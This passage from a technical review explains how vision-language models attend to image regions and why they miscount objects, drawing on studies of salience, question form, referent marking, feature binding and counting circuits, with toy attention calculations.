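| Itti–Koch | 37 | 42 | 35 | 41 |

GBVS matched gaze well mainly because it favoured the centre. Molmo's score fell much less after the correction for centre bias, so its map followed the content of each photograph more closely. A simple map of edge strength also kept most of its score, so a model could partly match human gaze just by following edges.

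The two large models differed most in how closely their maps followed edges. Molmo's maps correlated with edge strength at 0.45 in the social task and 0.38 in the describing task, compared with 0.03 and 0.06 for Qwen3.5. Molmo's maps also correlated at 0.56 with those of the spectral residual method. Christian and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5 may have followed people and objects instead of edges in the social task. In that task, its maps predicted brain activity better in areas that respond to objects, faces and bodies than in areas that process fine visual detail.

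These results, from two tasks that did not involve counting, make salience a plausible cause of bright patches in Molmo and a less likely one in Qwen3.5, at least in the heads the study selected. The study chose heads that matched gaze, which may have favoured heads that follow salient content, so the other heads in either model might behave differently. Part of the gap in gaze scores may come from resolution, because Qwen3.5's maps had 8 × 8 cells and Molmo's had 28 × 28.

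A salient object, such as a window, and an attention sink would both keep receiving high attention when the question changes, so this stability is not enough to tell them apart. The length of the attention-weighted value vector can help, because it should be small for a sink and may be large for a salient object. Position can also bias attention, since some models attend more to the border of the image.

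### The form of the question

Two questions can require the same visual information but produce different attention maps. A user could ask "How many red mugs are there?" or "Are there three red mugs?", or offer four numbers to choose from. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared these open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice forms in *Tinted Frames*. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 10,000 questions from GQA and about 300 from V*, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution images. Both sets mark the target objects with boxes. People checked samples of the rewritten questions and found that 92 to 97 per cent had the correct answer.

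The main measurements used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and attention rollout. A standard attention map shows only direct attention from one position to another. Rollout also follows indirect paths by multiplying the weights along them. If the answer position gives 0.5 of its attention to the question word "red", and "red" gave 0.4 of its attention to the plate in an earlier layer, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The full calculation also accounts for the information each token keeps from one layer to the next. However, rollout still treats a large weight on a sink as if that weight carried information.

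On the GQA questions, the target box received 19 per cent of the attention under the open-ended form, about 12 per cent under the yes/no form and 13 per cent under the multiple-choice form. On V*, the target's share fell by roughly half. The image as a whole also received less attention, the sinks received more, and the attention left on the image was more spread out. The attention maps were similar in early layers and diverged from about layer 12. Changing the form of the question made about three times as much difference as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

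Part of the difference may come from which word the model was writing, because *Tinted Frames* measured attention from the generated words. An open-ended answer often names something visible, whereas a yes/no answer does not. Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B used more image-focused heads for the first part of "Subway", which it had to read from an advertisement, than for the word "in".

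The form of the question also affected accuracy. Fan, Luo and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again in the other two forms. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each failed at least one of the new versions more than 15 per cent of the time. In a separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counting and spatial relations were among the least consistent tasks. The failure rates probably overstate the effect, because some of the original answers would have been lucky guesses and some of the rewritten questions were faulty.

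To test whether the change in attention affected the answers, the researchers raised attention on the target box towards its level for open-ended questions, while keeping total attention on the image the same. Accuracy on GQA rose by about 1.3 percentage points for both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On V*, it rose by 2.0 points for yes/no questions and 2.9 for multiple choice, or about six and nine questions out of 300. Raising attention to the whole image instead added only about 0.2 points on GQA.

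*Tinted Frames* describes misplaced attention as the main cause of the lost accuracy. The gains from the boost are evidence that it contributes, but they are small compared with an inconsistency rate above 15 per cent. The boost also used the annotated boxes to give the model the target's location, which might help with any form of question.

When comparing maps for the mug photograph, the form of the question should stay fixed. "How many red mugs are there?" and "Is there a window?" differ in both target and form, so if the red mugs are dimmer for the second question, either difference could be the reason. "How many windows are there?" would be a better second question because it changes only the target.

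### Partial matches

A blue mug has the same shape as a red mug and a red plate has the same colour, but the window shares neither. The attention formula may explain why the blue mug and the red plate should be brighter than the window. This is a hypothesis about how a head could work, and none of the experiments above tests it directly.

Suppose that a head represents each feature as a direction, with unrelated features at right angles. Let *r* stand for red, *m* for mug, *b* for blue, *p* for plate and *w* for window, each a vector of length 1. If the query for "red mug" is *r* + *m*, its scores with the four keys are

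$$\begin{aligned}(r+m)\cdot(r+m)&=2 &&\text{red mug}\\(r+m)\cdot(b+m)&=1 &&\text{blue mug}\\(r+m)\cdot(r+p)&=1 &&\text{red plate}\\(r+m)\cdot w&=0 &&\text{window}\end{aligned}$$

These are the same scores as in the earlier example with four visual tokens. The calculation counts shared features but does not require both features to be present. Each extra shared feature multiplies the weight by *e*, about 2.7, so the plate gets 2.7 times as much attention as the window, and the red mug gets 2.7 times as much as the plate.

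A longer query vector widens these ratios, and a head may respond to only one of the features. The table shows the weights for these hypothetical cases when one object of each kind is in view.

| Query | Red mug | Blue mug | Red plate | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and mug | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Red and mug, twice as long | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Red only, twice as long | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
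| Mug only, twice as long | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average of the last two heads | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The bottom row looks much like the top one, although neither of the averaged heads attended specifically to red mugs. One attended to red things and the other to mugs. An averaged map therefore cannot show whether the model has combined the two features, which it has to do to count the red mugs correctly.

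The number of distractors also matters. With one red mug, ten blue mugs and the window in view, the first query gives the red mug 0.21 of the attention and the blue mugs 0.76 in total. Each blue mug receives less attention than the red one, but together they receive more than three times as much. In a crowded picture, most of the attention can fall on objects that do not match the description, even if the head ranks every object correctly.

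This explanation assumes that a visual token can carry both kinds of feature, and one result is consistent with that. Fan, Tong and colleagues made images in which a single patch contained a whole object. For five of the six objects that the model recognised, it also answered questions about colour and number correctly. The sample was small, and the experiment did not measure whether attention favours partial matches. When the background and the object had different colours, the model often gave the background's colour instead of the object's. A token at the edge of a blue mug could likewise pick up some red from a plate behind it, which would raise its score for "red mug".

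Real queries and keys may not separate colour and shape this neatly. A model could also first mark the objects that match the whole description, and a later head could then use a query for that mark. In that case, the plate would get no extra attention.

Changing the question can help distinguish a partial match from a sink or a salient region. If a partial match explains why the plate is bright, asking "How many blue mugs are there?" instead of "How many red mugs are there?" should make the blue mugs brightest, reduce the red mugs to an intermediate level, and make the plate as dim as the window. If the plate stays bright, a partial match is not the only cause.

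### Which premise fails

If we treat the bright plate as evidence for the answer, we assume that the model took information from the plate, that this information affected the answer, and that it did so because of the question.

Attention sinks and inert tokens break the first premise, since the model seems to take little information from them.

Salience mainly stops attention from depending on the question. A high-contrast plate would have drawn the model's attention under any question, although the model may take in real information about the plate and that information may affect the answer.

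The form of the question can also make the third premise false, which is harder to notice because the map does change with the question. If the plate is bright for "Are there three red mugs?" but not for "How many red mugs are there?", its brightness depends on how the question is phrased rather than on the objects it asks about. The attention that moves to sinks violates the first premise instead.

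An object that partly matches the question can draw the model's attention without being counted. If the question mentions red, for example, a red plate draws attention, but the model may then use the plate's shape to leave it out of the count.

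## How a question marks objects as relevant

To leave the red plate out of a count of red mugs, a model has to separate the objects that match the question from those that don't. It could do this by adding information to the mugs' visual tokens that marks them as relevant. If it added the same mark to the plate's tokens, it might count the plate as a fourth mug. Song and colleagues looked for such a mark in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They put the question before the image so that the question could affect the visual tokens.

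### Finding the mark

Each of their images contained three simple shapes, such as a red heart, a blue cross and a green triangle. No two shapes in an image had the same colour or form. The questions belonged to three tasks:

- counting, as in "How many shapes are red in the image?"
- yes/no, as in "Is there a circle shape in the image?"
- spatial, as in "What shapes are above the green square?"

For each task and layer, Song and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that used an object's visual tokens to predict whether the object was a referent. They balanced the examples so that guessing would be right half the time. The probes were close to 50 per cent accurate in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late layers. The language model therefore adds the information as it processes the image.

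The researchers also replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of all the shapes in the image, or a description of three absent shapes. Probes trained on these versions performed at chance in every layer. An object's appearance and position are therefore not enough to identify it as a referent, and a prompt that only describes the objects does not mark any of them as one.

Even with these controls, the probe might detect only whether an object's colour appears in the prompt, because a counting question includes the referent's colour but not those of the other shapes. The spatial task makes this explanation less likely. The question "What shapes are above the green square?" names only the square, which the researchers left out of the comparison, but the probe still separated the referent from the remaining shape.

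### Adding and removing the mark

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the mark affects answers, Song and colleagues built a steering vector, a direction that they could add to an object's visual tokens. They built it in four steps:

1. Choose two questions about the same image, so that an object is a referent for only one of them. A red heart is a referent when the question is about red shapes but not when it is about blue ones.
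2. Run the model on both questions and record the heart's vectors at a given layer.
3. Subtract the vectors for the blue question from those for the red question.
4. Average the differences over many images and scale the result to length 1.

In symbols, the steering vector for layer *l* is

$$v_l=\frac{\bar d_l}{\lVert \bar d_l\rVert},\qquad \bar d_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_l(o_n\mid q_n^{+})-h_l(o_n\mid q_n^{-})\right]$$

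where *h_l* is the object's representation at that layer, *q⁺* is the question for which object *o* is a referent, and *q⁻* is the question for which it is not. The object looks the same in both runs, so most of the information about its appearance cancels. With invented numbers, the heart might be (5, 2, 3) for the red question and (5, 2, 1) for the blue one, which leaves (0, 0, 2).

Some question pairs used negation, such as "How many circle shapes?" and "How many not circle shapes?" Both questions mention circles, so the difference between them depends less on which attribute the prompt names. In InternVL3, including these pairs gave poor results for counting and yes/no questions, so the researchers left them out.

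To steer the model, the researchers scaled the vector by a chosen strength and added it to an object's tokens or subtracted it from them. Suppose an image has one green shape and the question is how many green shapes there are. Adding the vector to a blue cross can change the answer from 1 to 2, and subtracting it from the green shape can change the answer to 0. In the spatial task, they added it to one shape and subtracted it from the other to make the model name the wrong shape.

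The researchers tested 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly before steering. Steering changed the answer as intended about 60 per cent of the time for counting, and nearly always for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did worse, but sometimes changed a count from 1 to 0 or a "yes" to "no", probably by damaging the object's representation. The researchers therefore kept the steering strength below the level at which this began. A change from 1 to 2 is stronger evidence for the mark, because damage alone is unlikely to create an extra match.

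Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, which suggests that the model marks relevance in a fairly general way. The exception was the spatial task, whose vectors transferred poorly to counting. This matters because the spatial vector is the least likely to reflect words in the question. The counting vector may contain something specific to the named attribute as well as a general mark.

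Vectors built from the coloured shapes also changed answers about photographs. Song and colleagues used 100 images from COCO, each with at most four objects, and removed cluttered scenes by hand. No photograph contained two objects of the same class, so this test did not cover scenes with several mugs.

### What steering implies about miscounts

These results support the idea that a distractor can enter a count because the model internally marks it as a referent. If the red plate received this mark, later layers could count it as another red mug even if the model still represented it as a plate. In the steering experiment, the count rose without the blue cross becoming green.

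The experiments do not show that natural miscounts arise this way. The researchers chose the steering layers and strength that worked best on a separate set of examples, and a model may never mark a distractor that strongly by itself. They also steered only examples the model had answered correctly. A more direct test would take images the model miscounts, check whether the probe identifies a distractor as a referent, and subtract the steering vector from that distractor to see whether the count becomes correct. Song and colleagues report no such test. Given the lower success rate, they suggest that counting does not rely entirely on this mark.

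### Strengthening an object's features

The question also changes how strongly the visual tokens represent colour and shape, an effect that Song and colleagues call attribute modulation. To measure it, they computed a direction for each colour and shape. The direction for "red", for example, was the average vector of all red objects minus the average for all objects. An object's projection onto a direction measures how strongly its tokens represent that attribute.

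Prompting the model to focus on shape increased each object's projection onto its own shape, and prompting it to focus on colour did the same for colour. Questions that selected an object had a similar effect even when they didn't mention its attributes. When a prompt asked about the shape in front of another, the model's representation of the front object's colour and shape became stronger. In the spatial task, this strengthening appeared several layers after the probe could first identify the object in question. The model may therefore identify the relevant object in the middle layers and strengthen its features later.

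Song and colleagues then froze the referent's tokens from a chosen layer onwards. This made the model less confident in the correct colour or shape, whichever layer they started from. However, freezing stops every later change to those tokens, so it does not isolate attribute modulation. In a more specific test, they added or subtracted the direction for a colour or shape. Doing this at the referent changed the model's confidence much more than doing it at the other object.

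Modulation may not help a model exclude a distractor. If a question about red mugs strengthens "red" wherever it appears, it will also strengthen the red of a red plate. The model still has to establish that "red" and "mug" describe the same object.

### The binding problem

Keeping each object's features together is known as the binding problem. It arises when a model reuses the same representation of "red" for every red object. If a model simply added up the features in a scene (*r* for red, *b* for blue, *m* for mug and *p* for plate), it could not distinguish a red mug and a blue plate from a blue mug and a red plate:

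$$(r+m)+(b+p)=(b+m)+(r+p)$$

A model could avoid this by using a separate code for each combination, such as one for "red mug" and another for "red plate". With six colours and six shapes, it would need 36 codes instead of 12, and what it learned about red mugs would not carry over to red plates. Reusing features is more flexible, but the model then needs another way to record which features belong together.

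People who glimpse a green square and a red circle may make a binding error and report a red square. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. In the mug photograph, a model could similarly combine the red of the plate with the shape of a blue mug, count an extra red mug, and answer 4. If this were the cause, covering either the plate or both blue mugs should correct the count.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for signs of binding errors in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They asked the models to find a target among 4 to 50 distractors. When the target was a green circle among red circles, colour alone identified it, and accuracy was perfect however many distractors there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models had to combine colour and shape. Accuracy was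 about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially with more. Images of coloured spheres and cubes gave the same pattern, so the difficulty was not specific to telling letters apart.

The models also made more mistakes when describing scenes with many "feature triplets". A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A red mug, a blue mug and a red plate form a triplet, because the two mugs share a shape and the red mug and plate share a colour. The mug photograph contains six triplets, since any of the three red mugs can be combined with either blue mug and the plate.

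In a counting test, accuracy was highest when every object had a different colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. But when every object has the same colour and shape, a model cannot attach the wrong colour to a shape, so the errors must have another source, such as confusion about which object is which.

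These results describe models from 2024, and the researchers could not look inside the four main ones. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did look inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. Its representations of coloured shapes had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused features and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes, so the model mostly reuses features. In a search task, its attention to distractors went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target, as the partial-match hypothesis predicts. Newer models may bind features better, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in accuracy when objects are cluttered or share features.

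### Binding by location

A model can keep "red" and "mug" together by recording that both are in the same place. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found evidence for such location codes, which they call position IDs, in seven vision-language models. In their main task, a model saw several coloured shapes and completed a sentence that described all but one of them. It had to find the objects the sentence mentioned, work out which one it left out, and retrieve that object's features. In Qwen2-VL, different groups of attention heads in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27 did most of this processing.

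An earlier version of the paper, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), tested the location codes by swapping them. The researchers measured the average difference between the attention keys at two positions, then added it to the keys of the object at one position and subtracted it from the keys of the object at the other. When they asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

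They also found that the codes were weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this caused errors, they replaced the vector at the final position of the prompt with an average from images whose objects had more varied features. The missing object was in the same place in these images, so the average supplied a clearer code for the correct location. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

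| Grid of objects | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, location code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak location codes cause some of these errors. The rest must have another cause. The paper does not establish why shared features weaken the codes.

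### Pointers to image regions

A location code can act as a pointer to where later layers should read. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3-VL-8B creates and uses one. They showed the model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The image came before the question, so the model could not mark the star's visual tokens as relevant in the way Song and colleagues describe.

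Gandikota and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from one run of the model into a second run with a different image and question. If a copied activation contained a letter, the model should answer the second question with that letter. If it contained a location, the model should answer with whatever letter was at that location in the second image.

They found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

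- 16 "binding heads", in layers 15–21, compare the word "star" with the panels and store the location of the match at that word. Copying their output made the second run read the location from the first run in 85.9 per cent of cases. Random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1 per cent.
- 16 "relay heads" carry the location from the word "star" to the position where the model must answer.
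- 32 "gaze heads" use the location to attend to the panel and retrieve the letter.

If the binding heads selected the wrong panel, the gaze heads could read that panel correctly and still produce a wrong answer. An attention map of the gaze heads would then show where the model read but not why, because the cause would be at an earlier word. In the mug example, a map for the answer "4" might be bright on the plate because the model had already matched the plate to "red" or "mugs" in the question.

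As in the experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues, information from the image could also reach the answer through earlier text tokens. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads' attention to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 per cent of cases, because tokens between the word "star" and the answer had also received information about the letter from the image. Blocking that route as well reduced accuracy to 2.6 per cent.

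An earlier paper, *Gaze Heads* (2026), identified reading heads by where they attended while a model described comic panels. Gandikota and colleagues instead chose 32 heads by how much they affected the answer, and 23 of these were among the earlier paper's top 100. Copying the queries of those 100 heads redirected the answer in 64.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.0 per cent for the 32. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the 32 heads on the same letter-reading task. Even so, attention to the right region seems a useful but imperfect way to find the heads that determine the answer.

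Other models also select regions by location. Haputhanthri and colleagues describe "search heads" in Molmo-7B, which can count by writing each object's coordinates. When they replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where attention also matched the written coordinates most closely.

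Most of these experiments used simple shapes on plain backgrounds. Gandikota and colleagues also examined the model's lists of animals or objects in photographs. In 83.6 per cent of the lists, the gaze heads attended more to the object the model named next than to the one it had just named. When several objects match the question, the model also has to keep track of those it has already used, and a mistake at this stage is one way a count can go wrong.

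### When relevance depends on a relation

Some questions define the relevant objects by their relation to something else. A model that correctly recognises each object and its colour can still answer "What is the girl holding?" wrongly if it doesn't distinguish an object in her hand from one that is only nearby.

*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) tested whether models could use an image to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous sentence. One sentence, "The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book", can describe different combinations of objects in her hands. In one image, the girl has a pen tucked into her clothing. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, counted the pen as held and chose the wrong meaning. In another image for the same sentence, it correctly recognised that she was holding the pen and the book while the laptop was on a shelf.

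The model had little difficulty detecting the pen, but it seems to have mistaken a pen near the girl for one she was holding. The pen was a distractor that the model treated as a referent because it was the right kind of object in almost the right place. A model could make a similar error when asked how many mugs are on a plate if one mug stood just beside the plate.

The model had trouble with this type of sentence in general. It chose the correct meaning for 62.3 per cent of the images, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. Each sentence had three images, and the model got all three right for only 20 per cent of sentences. Human checkers chose the intended meaning for 93.3 per cent of the images, so unclear pictures explain only a small part of the difficulty.

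Lee and colleagues explained the pen error from the model's written reasoning, which may not describe how it reached its answer. They did not examine its attention or look for an internal signal marking the pen as relevant. A closer test would move the pen from the girl's clothing to her hand and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the model's answer stayed the same, it would be responding to the pen's presence and ignoring whether she held it.

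## Where a count goes wrong

A model that mistakes the red plate for a red mug will count one object too many. But a model can also pick out exactly the three red mugs and still answer 4, because selecting the right objects is only one part of counting.

### Four stages of counting

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, define the correct answer to a counting question as

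$$f(I,q)=\left|\{\,o\in g(I)\;:\;\text{match}(o,q)\,\}\right|$$

Here *g(I)* is the collection of objects in image *I*, match(*o*, *q*) is true if object *o* fits the description in question *q*, and the vertical bars mean the number of objects in the set. For the mug photograph, the set contains the three red mugs, so the answer is 3.

One scheme divides counting into identifying the target objects and enumerating them. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides it into recognising separate objects, sensing how many there are, and expressing that as a number. Combining the two schemes gives four stages, and a mistake at any of them could produce the answer 4.

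| Stage | What the model has to do | How three red mugs could become 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting referents | Find the objects that match the description | It includes the red plate or a blue mug |
| Keeping them apart | Treat each referent as one object | It treats one large mug as two |
| Adding them up | Form a total | Its internal total is closer to four than to three |
| Stating the number | Choose the right digit or word | It has the right total but gives "4" a higher probability than "3" |

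The stages describe the task, and a model may not carry them out separately or in this order. Mistakes can cancel out. If a model includes the plate but merges two mugs that touch, it will still answer 3, so a correct answer doesn't show that every stage worked.

Errors of one are common even in pictures without distractors. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models to count black dots on a white background, with one to ten dots in each picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number 76 per cent of the time and was within one of it 96 per cent of the time, so about a fifth of its answers were off by exactly one. Most of these errors probably occurred at larger counts, since the model's internal states formed separate clusters for one to four dots but overlapped for larger numbers. An answer of 9 for eight red mugs would therefore be weak evidence that the model had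 counted a distractor. An answer of 4 for three mugs would be somewhat stronger evidence, because a simple miscount is less likely with so few objects.

### Why averaging can lose the number

Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, argued that attention is poorly suited to counting objects. They were writing about earlier question-answering models, which summarised an image as an attention-weighted average.

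Attention weights add up to 1, so the output of a head is an average of value vectors. Suppose that a head gives all its attention to red mugs, and that every red mug has the same value vector *v*. With one mug in the picture, the weight is 1 and the output is *v*. With two mugs, each weight is 0.5 and the output is 0.5*v* + 0.5*v*, which is again *v*. For *n* identical mugs,

$$o=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,v=v$$

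The output is the same for any number of mugs, so later layers cannot recover the number from it.

The number survives if something else also receives attention. The following toy model illustrates this and does not describe any real system. Add one extra token, such as the start marker, with the same score *s* as each red mug and a value vector of zero. The share of attention on the mugs is then

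$$m(n)=\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+e^{s}}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The output is *m*(*n*) times *v*, so its length now depends on the number of mugs.

| Red mugs | Share of attention on them | Rise when one more is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Each added mug raises the share *m* by less than the one before. To recover the count, later layers would have to compute *m*/(1 − *m*), which becomes more sensitive to small errors in *m* as the count grows. With four mugs, an error of 0.01 in *m* gives a result between 3.8 and 4.3, which still rounds to 4. With nine mugs, the same error gives a result between 8.1 and 10.1, which could round to 8, 9 or 10. This would fit the pattern of accurate small counts and unreliable large ones, but so would many other mechanisms.

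If the red plate has the same score and value vector as a red mug, the share becomes 4/5, or 0.80, as it would with four red mugs, so the output is the same in both cases.

A distractor that matches only part of the description counts as a fraction of a red mug, equal to *e*^(−*d*) if its score is *d* lower than a red mug's. In the earlier example of partial matches, the blue mug and the red plate each scored 1 less than the red mug, so each counts as 0.37 of one. The photograph contains two blue mugs and one red plate, which together add 1.10 to the three red mugs, so the head's output would correspond to a count of 4.10. The model could then answer 4 without having mistaken any one object for a red mug. Covering one distractor would lower the count to 3.74, which still rounds to 4, so a researcher who covered them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. If the query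 vector were twice as long, each distractor would count as only 0.14 of a red mug and the total would round to 3.

Size causes a similar problem, because this toy model counts visual tokens and a real mug covers several. If one of three mugs is near the camera and covers twice as many tokens as each of the others, it would count as two, and the total would also be four.

Attention alone therefore gives a model no simple running total, and a head that ranks every object correctly can still contribute to a miscount. This does not prove that a transformer cannot count. It has many heads and layers, and its visual tokens encode location, so two mugs in different places do not have identical vectors. A model can also list the objects one by one, or point to each as it counts.

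### What distractors do to accuracy

Alghisi and colleagues measured the effect of distractors by adding shapes to pictures that contained only large magenta circles. Each picture was a 9 × 9 grid on a black background, with one to nine circles and at most one shape per cell. The question was always "How many magenta circles are there?" The circles stayed in place when the researchers added one, five or nine distractors, so any change in accuracy came from the distractors.

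They tested seven models. Two, CLIP and CoCa, choose the answer whose text best fits the image, and the other five generate text. Without distractors, the average accuracy on magenta circles was 59 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of distractor.

| Distractor | What it shares with the target | Average of seven models | InternVL3 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
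| Small red star | Nothing | −14.0 | +7.5 | −29.5 |
| Large red star | Size | −15.9 | +6.7 | −24.3 |
| Large magenta star | Size and colour | −19.3 | +2.8 | −27.2 |
| Large red circle | Size and shape | −23.1 | −2.2 | −27.7 |

On average, distractors did more harm the more they resembled the target, as the idea of partial matches predicts. Shape mattered somewhat more than colour, so if the same were true of the mug photograph, the blue mugs would cause more trouble than the red plate. But the experiment used only one target, chosen because models counted it best, so the ranking might differ for other objects.

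Qwen2-VL doesn't fit this pattern. Its accuracy fell most when the distractors were small red stars, which have nothing in common with the target, so resemblance cannot be the main reason for its errors. InternVL3 was the only model that improved overall. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that its training may have included many crowded scenes, which would make a nearly empty grid less familiar. But InternVL3's accuracy fell slightly when the distractors had the same shape as the target.

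The effect of the number of distractors also varied between models. One distractor lowered average accuracy by 13.8 points, five by 19.5 and nine by 20.8. LLaVA-OneVision's losses grew steadily, from 12.9 to 25.2 and then 32.8 points, roughly as we would expect if each distractor added a little to the total. Qwen2-VL lost between 26 and 28 points whether there was one distractor or nine. Having anything else in the picture seems to have disrupted its counting, an effect the toy model does not capture.

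These results show that distractors cause wrong counts, but accuracy alone doesn't show how. If a model sees three circles and five stars and is asked to count the circles, an answer of 8 suggests that it counted everything, 4 that it counted one star, and 2 that the stars made it miss a circle. All three answers lower accuracy by the same amount. Reporting whether the counts were too high or too low would be a simple way to help separate these explanations.

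The same study compared circles and other shapes placed close together with shapes spread across the grid. Five of the seven models did better with clustered objects, although Alghisi and colleagues had expected clustering to hurt because neighbouring objects might merge. InternVL3, for example, scored 67 per cent when objects were clustered and 55 per cent when they were scattered. PaliGemma 2 did worse with clustered objects, scoring 60 per cent compared with 78 per cent for scattered ones. Some models may therefore have trouble telling neighbouring objects apart, while others may have more trouble combining information from distant parts of an image.

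### Counting several kinds of object

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models count several kinds of object in one picture. Each picture showed black outlines of one, two or three kinds of shape (triangles, squares or circles) on a white background, with up to 20 of each kind and no overlaps. The model had to count each kind separately.

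Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 45 per cent with one kind of shape to 40 per cent with two and 31 per cent with three. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of them, fell from 60 to 56 to 45 per cent, and GPT-4o from 44 to 39 to 23 per cent. Even the best model miscounted two in five pictures with one kind of shape, though usually by a small margin, while the paper describes counting a single kind of shape as reliable.

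Triangles are distractors when the model counts circles, so some of the decline may come from mixing up the kinds of shape. However, pictures with three kinds also contained more shapes, and the model had to keep three totals instead of one. The experiment does not separate these causes, but researchers could do so by asking about either one kind or all three in the same picture.

Guo and colleagues also told the models to count all the shapes of one kind before moving on to the next. Accuracy was lower than the baseline for every model, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 35 per cent. The instruction should have helped if the models' only difficulty was mixing up the kinds. However, the comparison may be unfair, because the baseline pictures each contained only one kind of shape, so the models could not mix up kinds there.

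Giving the shapes random colours had no consistent effect across models. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, perhaps because the colours made the shapes easier to tell apart, but Qwen2.5-72B and Ernie 4.5 became less accurate. These mixed results are a reason not to generalise from a single model's miscounts.

### How the number reaches the answer

Che and colleagues traced the count through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. Like Gandikota and colleagues, they copied internal vectors from one run of the model into another, in this case to find which vectors carried the number.

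Copying the visual tokens changed the answer before layer 15. From layer 15 onwards, copying them had much less effect, and copying the last token of the prompt had more, with the strongest effect at layer 23. The correct digit became the model's most probable next word only in the last two layers. The number therefore seems to move from the image to the answer position between layers 15 and 22, and to become a specific digit after that. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift, but the older LLaVA-1.5-7B did not.

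Copying the vectors of the question words had almost no effect. This differs from the experiment by Gandikota and colleagues, in which the word "star" stored the location of the star. The tasks probably explain the difference. When the picture contains only dots, the model has to count every object, so it does not need to match a word with particular ones. It may process a question about red mugs among blue ones differently.

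To find out which attention heads were involved, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time. Only 43 of the 784 heads had a clear effect on the answer. They also developed a method called HeadLens, which converts a single head's output into the words it makes more probable. For one head in layer 19, the top word was the Chinese for "three". From these tests and the heads' attention, they describe four kinds:

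- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and extract basic features such as colour and shape.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18–24, attend to the image and carry information about number to the text.
- Counting aggregation heads, in the late layers, give little attention to the image and combine information that earlier heads have already moved.
- Awareness heads respond to the task more generally. Che and colleagues found two, one that registers whether any object is present and one whose output includes words such as "difficult" when there are many dots.

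The measurements don't separate the heads as neatly as the names suggest. Several heads meet only some of the criteria, and the evidence for the two awareness heads is mostly the words that HeadLens produced, which may not reflect what those heads do.

Heads that help to produce a count may appear on an attention map to give little attention to the objects. The head with the largest measured effect on the answer, in layer 26, gave the image just 3 per cent of its attention, so it would be almost dark on a map. Another important head, in layer 18, gave the image 94 per cent of its attention but only 13 per cent of that to the regions with dots. A distractor such as the red plate could also affect the count through heads that appear to give it little attention, although the pictures that Che and colleagues used contained no distractors.

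### Which stage fails

Several researchers have trained probes on the model's internal vectors to try to find the stage where counting fails. If a probe can recover the correct number at one stage but the model still gives the wrong answer, they conclude that the error occurs later.

Alghisi and colleagues attributed counting errors to the output layer, which converts the final vector into probabilities for words. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe trained on the final vector was almost always right, while the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate. The other models that generate text behaved similarly. They then retrained only the output layer, using simple pictures with different shapes and positions from those in the test. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, to 78 per cent, and by as much as 21 points in InternVL3.

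This is better evidence than the probe alone, since retraining only the output layer changed the model's answers. The final vector must have held information about the number that the original output layer did not use well. But when the researchers trained and tested the models on photographs, the gain was only 4.5 points, to an average of 62 per cent. The output layer therefore explains only a small part of the errors in realistic scenes.

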